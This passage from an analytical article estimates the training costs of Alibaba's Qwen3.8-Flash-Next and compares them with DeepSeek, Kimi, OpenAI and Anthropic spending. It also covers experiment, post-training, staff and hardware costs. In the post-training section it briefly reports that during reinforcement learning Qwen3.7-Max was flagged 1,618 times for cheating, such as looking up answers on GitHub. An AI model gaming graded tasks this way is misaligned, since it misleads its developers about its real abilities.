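| $2.69 per GPU-hour | 300,000 | $0.8 million | $6.9 million |
| 7.3 and 17.3 billion active parameters | 365,000 | $0.7 million | $5.2 million |

The last row uses the parameter counts calculated earlier from the models' published dimensions. It is the only row in which the ratio between the two models changes noticeably, from 8.5 to 7.1. The other changes affect both models equally.

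Several assumptions could be wrong in the same direction, so the plausible range is wide. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next would cost about $2.5 million to train with 15 trillion tokens, 7.3 billion active parameters, 200 trillion operations per second and a price of $2.69 per hour. It would cost about $170,000 with 6 trillion tokens and $1.16 per hour, the price implied by one published estimate for DeepSeek-V3. Even the upper end of this range is low for a model of this quality.

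### Chinese models with published figures

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known case of a low reported training cost. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million GPU-hours in total, including 119,000 for adapting the model to longer inputs and 5,000 for post-training. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, this comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek said it trained the model on its own cluster, so the figure is a calculated rental value, not an amount it paid to a cloud provider. The company also said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

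DeepSeek's GPU-hour figure is plausible for a model of this size. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently estimated about 2.5 million GPU-hours, a tenth lower than DeepSeek's figure. Its dollar estimate was $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's, almost entirely because it assumed a lower price per hour. At RunPod's highest H100 price, the same training would cost $7.5 million. The dollar figure for a single run can thus vary by more than a factor of two, mainly because of the assumed hourly price.

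DeepSeek later published the cost of turning V3's base model into R1, which solves problems by reasoning at length before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts the additional training at 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000:

- 101,000 hours for R1-Zero, an experimental version that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone
- 5,000 hours for creating worked examples
- 41,000 hours for R1 itself

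*Nature* published a version of the study by Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in September 2025. The $294,000 is the cost of the stages added to the base model. Including the cost of training the base model brings the total to about $5.9 million.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, while V4-Pro has 49 billion and was trained on 33 trillion. The method used for Qwen gives training costs of about $3.5 million for V4-Flash and $13.5 million for V4-Pro. These estimates may be slightly low because the formula doesn't count the training that DeepSeek sometimes had to repeat after loss spikes.

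*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that DeepSeek trained on 45 trillion tokens of text and images. The model uses 16 billion active parameters when it generates text but only 8 billion when it processes its input, because most input tokens can skip the upper half of the network. Training probably uses all 16 billion, since the model has to predict the next token at every position. On that assumption, the estimated training cost is about $6 million, ten times the starting estimate for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

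Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has 32 billion active parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Its final run would have cost about $4.1 million on the same assumptions.

MiniMax, another Chinese company, reported only the cost of reinforcement learning for its M1 model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists it as about 258,000 H800-hours and $0.53 million. This is nearly as much as the starting estimate for all of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's pre-training, which suggests that post-training can be a large part of a model's cost when pre-training is cheap.

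### US models

Several US developers have published GPU-hours or token counts for open models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is the most interesting comparison because it is about as large as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and has about 5 billion active parameters. Lu and colleagues put its training at 2.1 million H100-hours, or $4.2 million at $2 per hour. That is seven times as many GPU-hours as in the starting case for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

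OpenAI has not published the number of training tokens for gpt-oss-120b, so the reason for the gap is unclear. At 400 trillion operations per second per GPU, 2.1 million GPU-hours would be enough to train the model on nearly 100 trillion tokens. OpenAI may have used much of that time for reinforcement learning, or its GPUs may have run much more slowly. If GPUs generally run slowly when training such small, sparse models, the estimate for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is too low.

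Olmo 3.1 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, uses all its 32 billion parameters for every token. Lu and colleagues list its training run at 6.1 trillion tokens, about 1.376 million H100-hours and about $2.75 million. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next would have needed a little over a third as many FLOPs, even though it trained on twice as many tokens.

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, from December 2025, is the closest match in total computation. It has about 3 billion active parameters, half as many as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and was trained on 25 trillion tokens, about twice the number assumed for the Qwen model. The estimated cost is again about $0.6 million, so a final run of this size is not unusual for a small model. Alibaba's claim that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next matches a much more expensive model is unusual.

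#### Closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI don't publish the sizes and token counts of their leading closed models, so outsiders have to estimate the computation from other evidence, such as the size of a company's data centres and the length of a training run.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its database to use more than 10²⁶ FLOPs. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOPs would cost about $139 million at 400 trillion operations per second and $2 per hour. It would use more than 200 times the computation in the starting case for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

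Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in total on the final training runs of all the models released from its 2024 work, including GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, the later GPT-5 probably used less computation in its final run than GPT-4.5 did, so a newer and better model doesn't always need a bigger run. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

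Epoch AI found that the cost of final training runs for frontier models had grown 2.4-fold per year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1). More recent data suggest somewhat slower growth. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and finds that the record cost has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, or about twofold per year, which is at the bottom of Epoch AI's range. Both sources count energy and a share of the hardware's purchase price instead of rent, so their dollar figures aren't directly comparable with DeepSeek's.

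### The runs side by side

The table uses a price of about $2 per GPU-hour. Where the developer gave only the model's size and token count, the GPU-hours are estimates based on 400 trillion operations per second per GPU. Two rows cover only part of a model's training.

| Model | Date | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOPs (10²⁴) | GPU-hours | Cost | Who gave the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
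| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | 6 billion | 12 trillion, assumed | 0.43 | 0.3 million, estimated | $0.6 million | Alibaba, size only |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 2026 | 17 billion | 36 trillion, assumed | 3.7 | 2.6 million, estimated | $5.1 million | Alibaba, size only |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 | 2.79 million | $5.6 million | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek-R1, added training only | January 2025 | 37 billion | – | – | 0.15 million | $0.3 million | DeepSeek |
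| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 | 1.7 million, estimated | $3.5 million | DeepSeek, size and tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 | 6.7 million, estimated | $13.5 million | DeepSeek, size and tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 | 3.0 million, estimated | $6.0 million | DeepSeek, size and tokens |
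| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 | 2.1 million, estimated | $4.1 million | Moonshot AI, size and tokens |
| MiniMax-M1, reinforcement learning only | June 2025 | – | – | – | 0.26 million | $0.5 million | Lu and colleagues |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 | 2.38 million | $4.8 million | Meta, all but the cost |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 5 billion | not published | – | 2.1 million | $4.2 million | Lu and colleagues, GPU-hours |
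| Olmo 3.1 32B | December 2025 | 32 billion | 6.1 trillion | 1.2 | 1.38 million | $2.75 million | Lu and colleagues |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | 3 billion | 25 trillion | 0.45 | 0.3 million, estimated | $0.6 million | Nvidia, size and tokens |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | not published | not published | over 100 | over 69 million, estimated | over $139 million | Epoch AI, estimated FLOPs |

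The final training run of Qwen3.7-Plus was already cheap. Its estimated cost is slightly below the reported cost of DeepSeek-V3 and less than half the estimate for V4-Pro. A run at one-ninth of that cost would save Alibaba about $4.5 million, which is tiny compared with the 380 billion yuan it has pledged for AI.

#### DeepSeek's savings came from a different trade

DeepSeek has also matched older models with smaller ones, but it trained the smaller models on more text. V4-Flash has about a third as many active parameters as V3.2, a later model the same size as V3. In DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of V4-Flash scored higher on 17 of 24 benchmarks. But DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on more than twice as many tokens as V3, so by the formula, training it took only 24% less computation.

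The same is true of V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek reports that its base model has knowledge, reasoning and coding abilities comparable to those of V4-Pro, with a third of the total parameters. It was trained on 45 trillion tokens, compared with 33 trillion for V4-Pro. If training uses all 16 billion active parameters, V4.1-Flash needed about 45% as many FLOPs as V4-Pro.

Alibaba cut both the number of parameters and the amount of training text, and claims a ninefold saving. DeepSeek's results don't contradict this, because DeepSeek may have accepted longer training to get a model that is cheaper to run. But they show that the saving Alibaba claims is large even among recent Chinese models, which share some of Qwen's methods. Like Alibaba, DeepSeek used Muon to train V4, and V4.1-Flash has a lookup table similar to Qwen's.

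### The precedent of Qwen3-Next

The closest precedent is Alibaba Cloud's claim in September 2025 that Qwen3-Next surpassed the older Qwen3-32B at less than 10% of that model's training cost, "measured in GPU hours". Alibaba Cloud's more detailed post gives the figure as 9.3%.

This ratio also comes from a smaller number of active parameters and a shorter run, but the proportions differ from those in 2026:

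| | Qwen3-Next and Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 3 and 32 billion, 10.7-fold cut | 6 and 17 billion, 2.8-fold cut |
| Tokens | 15 and 36 trillion, 2.4-fold cut | 3-fold cut |
| FLOPs, by the formula | 26-fold cut | 8.5-fold cut |
| Saving according to Alibaba | 10.8-fold, in GPU-hours | about 9-fold, in FLOPs |
| Total parameters | from 32 up to 80 billion | from 397 down to 125 billion |

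Operations in Qwen3-Next took about 2.4 times as long by the earlier calculation, and this slowdown cancelled out nearly all of the saving from training on less text. The remaining saving almost exactly matched the cut in active parameters.

The 2025 headline figure compares GPU-hours and the 2026 one compares FLOPs, though the two look alike. Alibaba could have claimed a 26-fold saving in FLOPs in 2025, but it reported the smaller saving in GPU-hours, which reflect spending more closely. This shows that it can measure GPU-hours and was once willing to publish the comparison, so the lack of a GPU-hour figure for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is a real gap.

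The size of the saving in 2025 also depended heavily on which older model Alibaba used for comparison. Qwen3-32B is dense, which made it expensive to train for its size. Comparing against it mostly shows the benefit of switching to a mixture of experts, which developers already knew about. Against the sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B, Alibaba claimed a smaller saving, of more than 20% of the GPU-hours. That comparison is better evidence about the new design, but it didn't make the headlines. Both models in Alibaba's 2026 comparison are sparse, so switching to a mixture of experts can't explain the ninefold figure.

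#### What the older claim says about the newer one

The 2025 model, Qwen3-Next, suggests that a developer can train on much less text without better data. Alibaba Cloud said the model's 15 trillion training tokens were sampled uniformly from Qwen3's 36 trillion, so the smaller set should have been about as good on average as the whole. Qwen3-Next's base model still beat Qwen3-32B's on most of Alibaba's benchmarks.

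This makes it more believable that Alibaba could cut the training text to a third in 2026 without a large loss of quality. But Qwen3-Next had two and a half times as many total parameters as Qwen3-32B, which could make up for some of the reduction in text. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has less than a third as many total parameters as its predecessor, though its lookup table adds some capacity.

The precedent also suggests a higher dollar estimate. If Qwen3-32B ran at 400 trillion operations per second per GPU, it took 4.8 million GPU-hours, and Qwen3-Next, at 9.3% of that, took about 450,000. Qwen3-Next would then have cost about $0.9 million, which is more than the starting estimate for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, even though Qwen3-Next has only half as many active parameters. Each GPU would have completed only about 170 trillion useful operations per second.

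At that speed, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next would have taken about 710,000 GPU-hours and cost $1.4 million. Qwen3.7-Plus would have cost about $12 million if its chips had run at the same speed. Alibaba has probably improved its training software since 2025, so these figures are more likely to be too high than too low.

### Comparing a ratio with a sum of money

Alibaba's "one-ninth" can be compared with DeepSeek's $5.576 million, another figure associated with a cheap Chinese model, only if the older Qwen model's training cost is known. The 2025 and 2026 claims both describe a reduction of about 90%, but on the estimates above, the first saved about $8.7 million and the second about $4.5 million.

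Training runs whose model size and token count are known can be compared more fairly in FLOPs, which don't depend on chip prices. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick each used between 2 and 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. The token count for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has to be assumed, but even with 45 trillion tokens, nearly four times the assumed number, its training would have used 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, less than any of the other three.

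However, computation is a poor measure of efficiency unless the models being compared are equally good. Nine of the benchmarks in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* also appear in DeepSeek's results for its V4 base models. On these nine, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next averages 81.9, V4-Pro 80.8 and V4-Flash 78.1. If these scores are taken at face value, Alibaba's model matches V4-Pro with less than a twentieth of the computation.

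The real difference in efficiency is probably much smaller. Each company ran its own tests, and the Qwen team let its model reason step by step on several of them, which can raise scores considerably. Such differences, or a greater share of mathematics in its training text, could account for more than eight points of Qwen's lead on MATH. V4-Pro leads by more than five points on MMMLU, the multilingual exam.

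The nine shared tests also don't measure recall of specific facts, which seems to need a larger model. On Simple-QA verified, which does measure it, DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 55.2 and V4-Flash 30.1, although they were less than two points apart on MMLU. Alibaba's comparison of base models doesn't include this test. A model with 6 billion active parameters could therefore match much more expensive ones on academic exams while answering far fewer factual questions correctly.

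## What a final-run figure leaves out

The estimate of $600,000 to $1 million for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next covers one successful pre-training run. Alibaba also paid for the experiments behind the design, post-training, preparing the training text, staff, and machines. The one-ninth ratio excludes these expenses, some of which probably cost more than the run.

### Experiments

The Qwen team gives both the model size and the token count for 17 experimental runs in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*. The standard formula gives their computation:

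| Experiment | Runs | Active parameters | Tokens per run | FLOPs, all runs (10²³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet and two alternatives | 3 | 3 billion | 480 billion | 0.26 |
| Residual stream designs | 4 | 3 billion | 560 billion | 0.40 |
| Batch size and warmup | 5 | 0.89 billion | 4 trillion | 1.07 |
| Learning rate | 5 | 7 billion | 419 billion | 0.88 |
| Total | 17 | | | 2.6 |

If the final run used 12 trillion tokens, it took about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOPs, and these experiments add 60% to that. At the speed and price in the starting estimate, they cost about $360,000.

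A few other runs are described well enough for a rough estimate. The two runs that the team compared with the first 276 billion tokens of the production run took about 0.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, assuming their models were the same size as the production model. Training a version that kept full attention during the final phase on long texts took about 0.3 × 10²³, mostly for comparing tokens with one another. With an early test of the wider residual stream, the total comes to 3.2 × 10²³, or three-quarters of the compute used in the final run.

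The tests of the lookup table could add much more. They involved another 17 models, each trained on 300 tokens per active parameter, but the team doesn't give the models' size. Training a model with N active parameters this way takes 6 × N × 300N = 1,800N² FLOPs. If N was 1 billion, the 17 runs took 0.3 × 10²³ FLOPs in total. If N was 3 billion, they took 2.8 × 10²³, and the experiments together used more computation than the final run.

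Even that total would leave out the stress tests, the small runs behind the new batch-size formula, and experiments that the team mentions without giving results. For example, the team found no consistent gains from merging similar tokens in the lookup table, dividing the table unevenly between pairs and triples of tokens, or grouping its entries by frequency.

Research compute also changes the comparison with Qwen3.7-Plus. If each model needed 3.2 × 10²³ FLOPs of experiments, Qwen3.7-Plus would have taken a little over five times as much compute overall, instead of 8.5 times. Alibaba hasn't said how much research went into the older model, so the real ratio could be higher or lower. Counting all the experiments toward Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is also somewhat unfair, since the design is a preview of Qwen4 and Alibaba can reuse the results.

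### Post-training

In pre-training, the text already exists, so a GPU can process thousands of tokens of it at once. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate its own training material. For an agent task, this works roughly as follows:

1. The model attempts the task, producing one token after another and waiting whenever it runs a command or opens a web page.
2. A program grades the result, for example by running the code that the model wrote.
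3. The model attempts the same task several more times, so that the training program can compare better and worse attempts.
4. The training program runs forward and backward passes over the attempts and adjusts the parameters.

In reinforcement learning, generating text one token at a time uses GPUs inefficiently, and a few very long attempts can hold up a whole batch. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, assumes that GPUs reach 15 to 35% of their maximum speed in pre-training. For reinforcement learning, it assumes 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix.

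Suppose Alibaba gave Qwen3.8-Flash-Next 1,000 tasks per update, with 16 attempts at each and 100,000 tokens per attempt, which is close to the model's average of 108,000 per task in the Artificial Analysis tests. Each update would involve 1.6 billion tokens. Generating a token takes about 12 billion operations and learning from it takes another 36 billion, so 1,000 updates would take 7.7 × 10²² FLOPs, or 18% of the final pre-training run. But if the GPUs were H100s running at 8% of their maximum speed, the updates would take about 270,000 GPU-hours, nearly as many as the 300,000 estimated for pre-training.

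Training on less text does not reduce the cost of reinforcement learning. Each token costs a little over a third as much because Qwen3.8-Flash is smaller, but in outside tests it used three times as many tokens per task as Qwen3.7-Plus. If its attempts during training were longer by the same factor, reinforcement learning was no cheaper than it was for Qwen3.7-Plus.

#### What Alibaba and others have said about its scale

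Alibaba has described its reinforcement learning in some detail but not its cost. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.7*, the May 2026 announcement of the large model Qwen3.7-Max, reports that the company "aggressively" expanded the quality and diversity of its training environments, the simulated workplaces in which a model practises. The training software separates each task from its harness and from the program that checks the answer, so one task can appear in many combinations. Alibaba Cloud says this adds very little cost. That is plausible for creating the tasks, but the model still has to attempt every combination.

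The announcement also mentions reinforcement-learning experiments of more than 80 hours on software tasks. During these, Qwen3.7-Max made over 10,000 calls to check for cheating, such as looking up the answer on GitHub, and flagged 1,618 cases. The duration is of little use for estimating the cost without the number of chips. An 80-hour experiment takes about 20,000 GPU-hours on 256 chips and about 164,000 on 2,048.

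For Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba lengthened the tasks to as much as several days' worth of work, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article on the education company DeepLearning.AI's website. It also used more complicated folders of files and a wider range of harnesses. Grading needs chips too, because it included running code, judging text and images against written criteria, and having other agents inspect the results. Alibaba may have used the same system for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which came out the same month and is strong on similar tasks, but it hasn't said so.

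According to DeepSeek's figures, its post-training has grown from almost nothing. It took 0.2% of V3's GPU-hours in 2024, and the extra training for R1 came to 5% of V3's total. In its V3.2 report a year later, DeepSeek put the post-training budget at more than 10% of the pre-training cost. A similar percentage for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next would be only $60,000 to $100,000, but percentages from large models may not apply to a small one with unusually cheap pre-training. The half a million dollars MiniMax spent on reinforcement learning for M1 may be a better guide to the absolute cost.

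### Training text and teacher models

Preparing the training text takes computation as well as labour. Alibaba hasn't published figures for this, but the forward pass of a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token, which is enough to estimate some typical steps:

| Step | FLOPs (10²³) | Compared with the final run |
|---|---|---|
| A 1-billion-parameter model rates 36 trillion tokens for quality | 0.7 | 17% |
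| Qwen3.8-Max writes 1 trillion tokens of synthetic text | 1.9 | 44% |
| Qwen3.8-Max computes its predictions for 12 trillion tokens, for the smaller model to imitate | 23 | 5 times |
| Alibaba trains Qwen3.8-Max on 36 trillion tokens | 205 | 47 times |

Qwen3.8-Max has 95 billion active parameters, so any use of it is expensive compared with training a model with 6 billion. Its token count in the last row is a guess.

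These are example costs, and Alibaba has not said that it took any of these steps for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The third row is unlikely because Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max only 24 days before Qwen3.8-Flash, so the finished version could hardly have been the teacher for a whole pre-training run. An earlier version or Qwen3.7-Max could have been the teacher, and any of these models could have supplied examples for post-training. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* says Qwen3.8-27B was distilled from Qwen3.8-Max but doesn't mention the Flash models.

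How much of the cost of training the teacher, Qwen3.8-Max, to count toward its student, Qwen3.8-Flash, is partly an accounting choice. Alibaba would have trained Qwen3.8-Max anyway to sell access to it, so one could argue that Flash's cost should include only the computation used to produce the teacher's answers. But a developer without a large model of its own couldn't repeat the result at the same cost.

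### Staff, failed runs and hardware

The technical report names 36 contributors. If each cost Alibaba $200,000 a year and spent six months on the project, their pay came to $3.6 million, six times the starting estimate for the final run. The annual cost and the six months are both guesses, but even a quarter of that total would exceed the estimate for the run. The list also seems to cover mainly the people who worked on architecture and training, not those who collected the text or did the post-training.

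A failed run costs as much per hour as a successful one. The production run had no loss spikes, so failures probably added little to its cost. Abandoned designs may have cost more. The team tried a design that read only two of the four residual streams, and the model looked fine until after post-training, when they rejected it. Denain and Wu also count models that a company trains but never releases.

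The rental price of $2 per GPU-hour doesn't show how much it costs to buy the machines. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, a cluster of 2,048 GPUs costs $61 million, not including the buildings and network. The final run would use the cluster for about six days. Charging the run for only those six days is reasonable if the cluster stays in use for the rest of its service life, but its owner still needs the $61 million up front.

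Alibaba might also train its models on its own chips. Alibaba Cloud describes a test in which Qwen3.7-Max spent 35 hours improving software for an accelerator from T-Head, Alibaba's chip subsidiary. If Alibaba does train on such chips, a market rental price would be even less informative, because the real cost would include designing them.

### The dispute over DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known argument about these omissions concerns DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure covers only the official training run, priced at rental rates. The company said when it published the figure that earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data were not included. When R1 made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, many people took the figure as the cost of building a leading AI model from scratch.

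Critics then counted the cost of DeepSeek's hardware. SemiAnalysis estimated that month that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, a generation that includes the H100 and H800. It estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion in total, plus $944 million to operate. Anthropic's Dario Amodei cited reports of the same number of chips, which he valued at around $1 billion, though he said he couldn't be certain the reports were true. He argued that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of US AI companies.

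SemiAnalysis estimated the cost of DeepSeek's servers, while DeepSeek reported what V3's final training run would have cost in rented chip time. The first figure is nearly 300 times the second. But a fleet of 50,000 chips provides 438 million chip-hours a year, and V3's final run used 0.6% of that. The rest was available for experiments, other models, customers and the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek. So DeepSeek could have trained V3 for the equivalent of $5.6 million in rent on machines that cost far more than a billion dollars. The size of the fleet is an outside estimate. DeepSeek's figure is easier to check, and it is consistent with the model's size and token count.

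Neither number is the cost of developing V3, because the first leaves out the research and the second includes equipment that served many other purposes. Denain and Wu found that final runs made up 10 to 23% of the computing costs of development at three other companies. If the same range applied to V3, its development would have cost between $25 million and $58 million, excluding staff.

The same method gives roughly $3 million to $10 million for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. This estimate is very loose because the percentages describe whole companies over a year rather than single models. Denain and Wu also count post-training as part of the final run, whereas Alibaba's ratio leaves it out.

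### How companies divide their spending

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which the final runs of its released models took 9.6%. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. This is an outside estimate for one company, so Denain and Wu repeated the exercise for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), which had to publish their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. They worked out the cost of each company's final runs from the computation used by its models and compared it with the reported spending:

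| | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs | Final runs (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Zhipu, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

These shares are very uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, though Denain and Wu note that this is too low because the total still includes MiniMax's video research. Zhipu's reported spending covers computing services from other companies but not the machines it owns. The shares are also of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOPs because experiments tend to use GPUs less efficiently.

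Epoch AI concludes elsewhere that copying has not let MiniMax and Zhipu avoid the cost of experiments. Companies behind the leaders could need fewer experiments because they can read the leaders' papers or train on answers from the leaders' models, but only MiniMax's higher final-run share fits this explanation. Alibaba also ran dozens of experiments of its own, even though its new design builds on published work by Google, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others.

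Computing for research is itself only part of a company's costs. Epoch AI combined the two listing documents with press reports about Anthropic, in millions of dollars:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Zhipu, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| R&D computing | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing to serve customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
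| Other | – | 86 | 48 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Research computing was the largest expense at all three companies, at 42 to 59% of the total. Staff accounted for 15% at MiniMax and 23% at Zhipu. One Epoch AI analysis lists almost the same research spending for MiniMax over nine months as the other lists over twelve, so one of the periods is probably mislabelled. Correcting it would change MiniMax's percentages somewhat but not the general pattern.

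### Why spending rises while final runs get cheaper

Anthropic's accounts show how fast the total can grow. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, another Epoch AI analysis, Josh You puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year, and Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026.

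Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development. Downing estimates that less than a third went to running Claude for customers.

Anthropic's updated filing of 2 November 2026 adds the third quarter. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts the company's operating expenses at $17.5 billion, about $6.9 billion more than in the previous quarter. Revenue was $17 billion, so the company made an operating loss of $567 million. The company's explanation cited mainly $5 billion of computing under short-term contracts and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, as quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Short-term computing costs Anthropic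 much more than long-term contracts do, so part of the increase comes from higher prices rather than more computation. The company has also signed commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure.

Cheaper final runs can do little to slow such growth. If final runs make up 10% of research computing, cutting their cost to a ninth reduces the research bill by about 9%. A budget that grows fourfold a year would grow back by that amount in less than a month.

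Developers also have good reasons to spend what they save. A team that can train a model for $1 million instead of $9 million can try more designs or build a larger model with the same chips. Alibaba did both in August 2026, when it released Qwen3.8-Max alongside the Flash models. On the assumptions used for Flash, with 36 trillion tokens, the final run of Qwen3.8-Max would have cost about $28 million. That is several times the $4.5 million saved by training Flash instead of another Qwen3.7-Plus.

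Lower prices can also raise the total cost of serving customers, if use grows faster than the cost of each answer falls. At Anthropic, price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan, but total revenue still rose by more than $5 billion because customers used the models more. Alibaba, which charges very little for Qwen3.8-Flash, would need many more chips if its customers responded the same way.

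Companies have to order those chips and build data centres years before they know how much each model will cost to train. Alibaba's pledge of 380 billion yuan over three years is about $19 billion a year, or $2 million an hour. At that rate, Alibaba spends the estimated cost of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's final run in about half an hour or less. Much of the money presumably pays for machines that its cloud customers will use.
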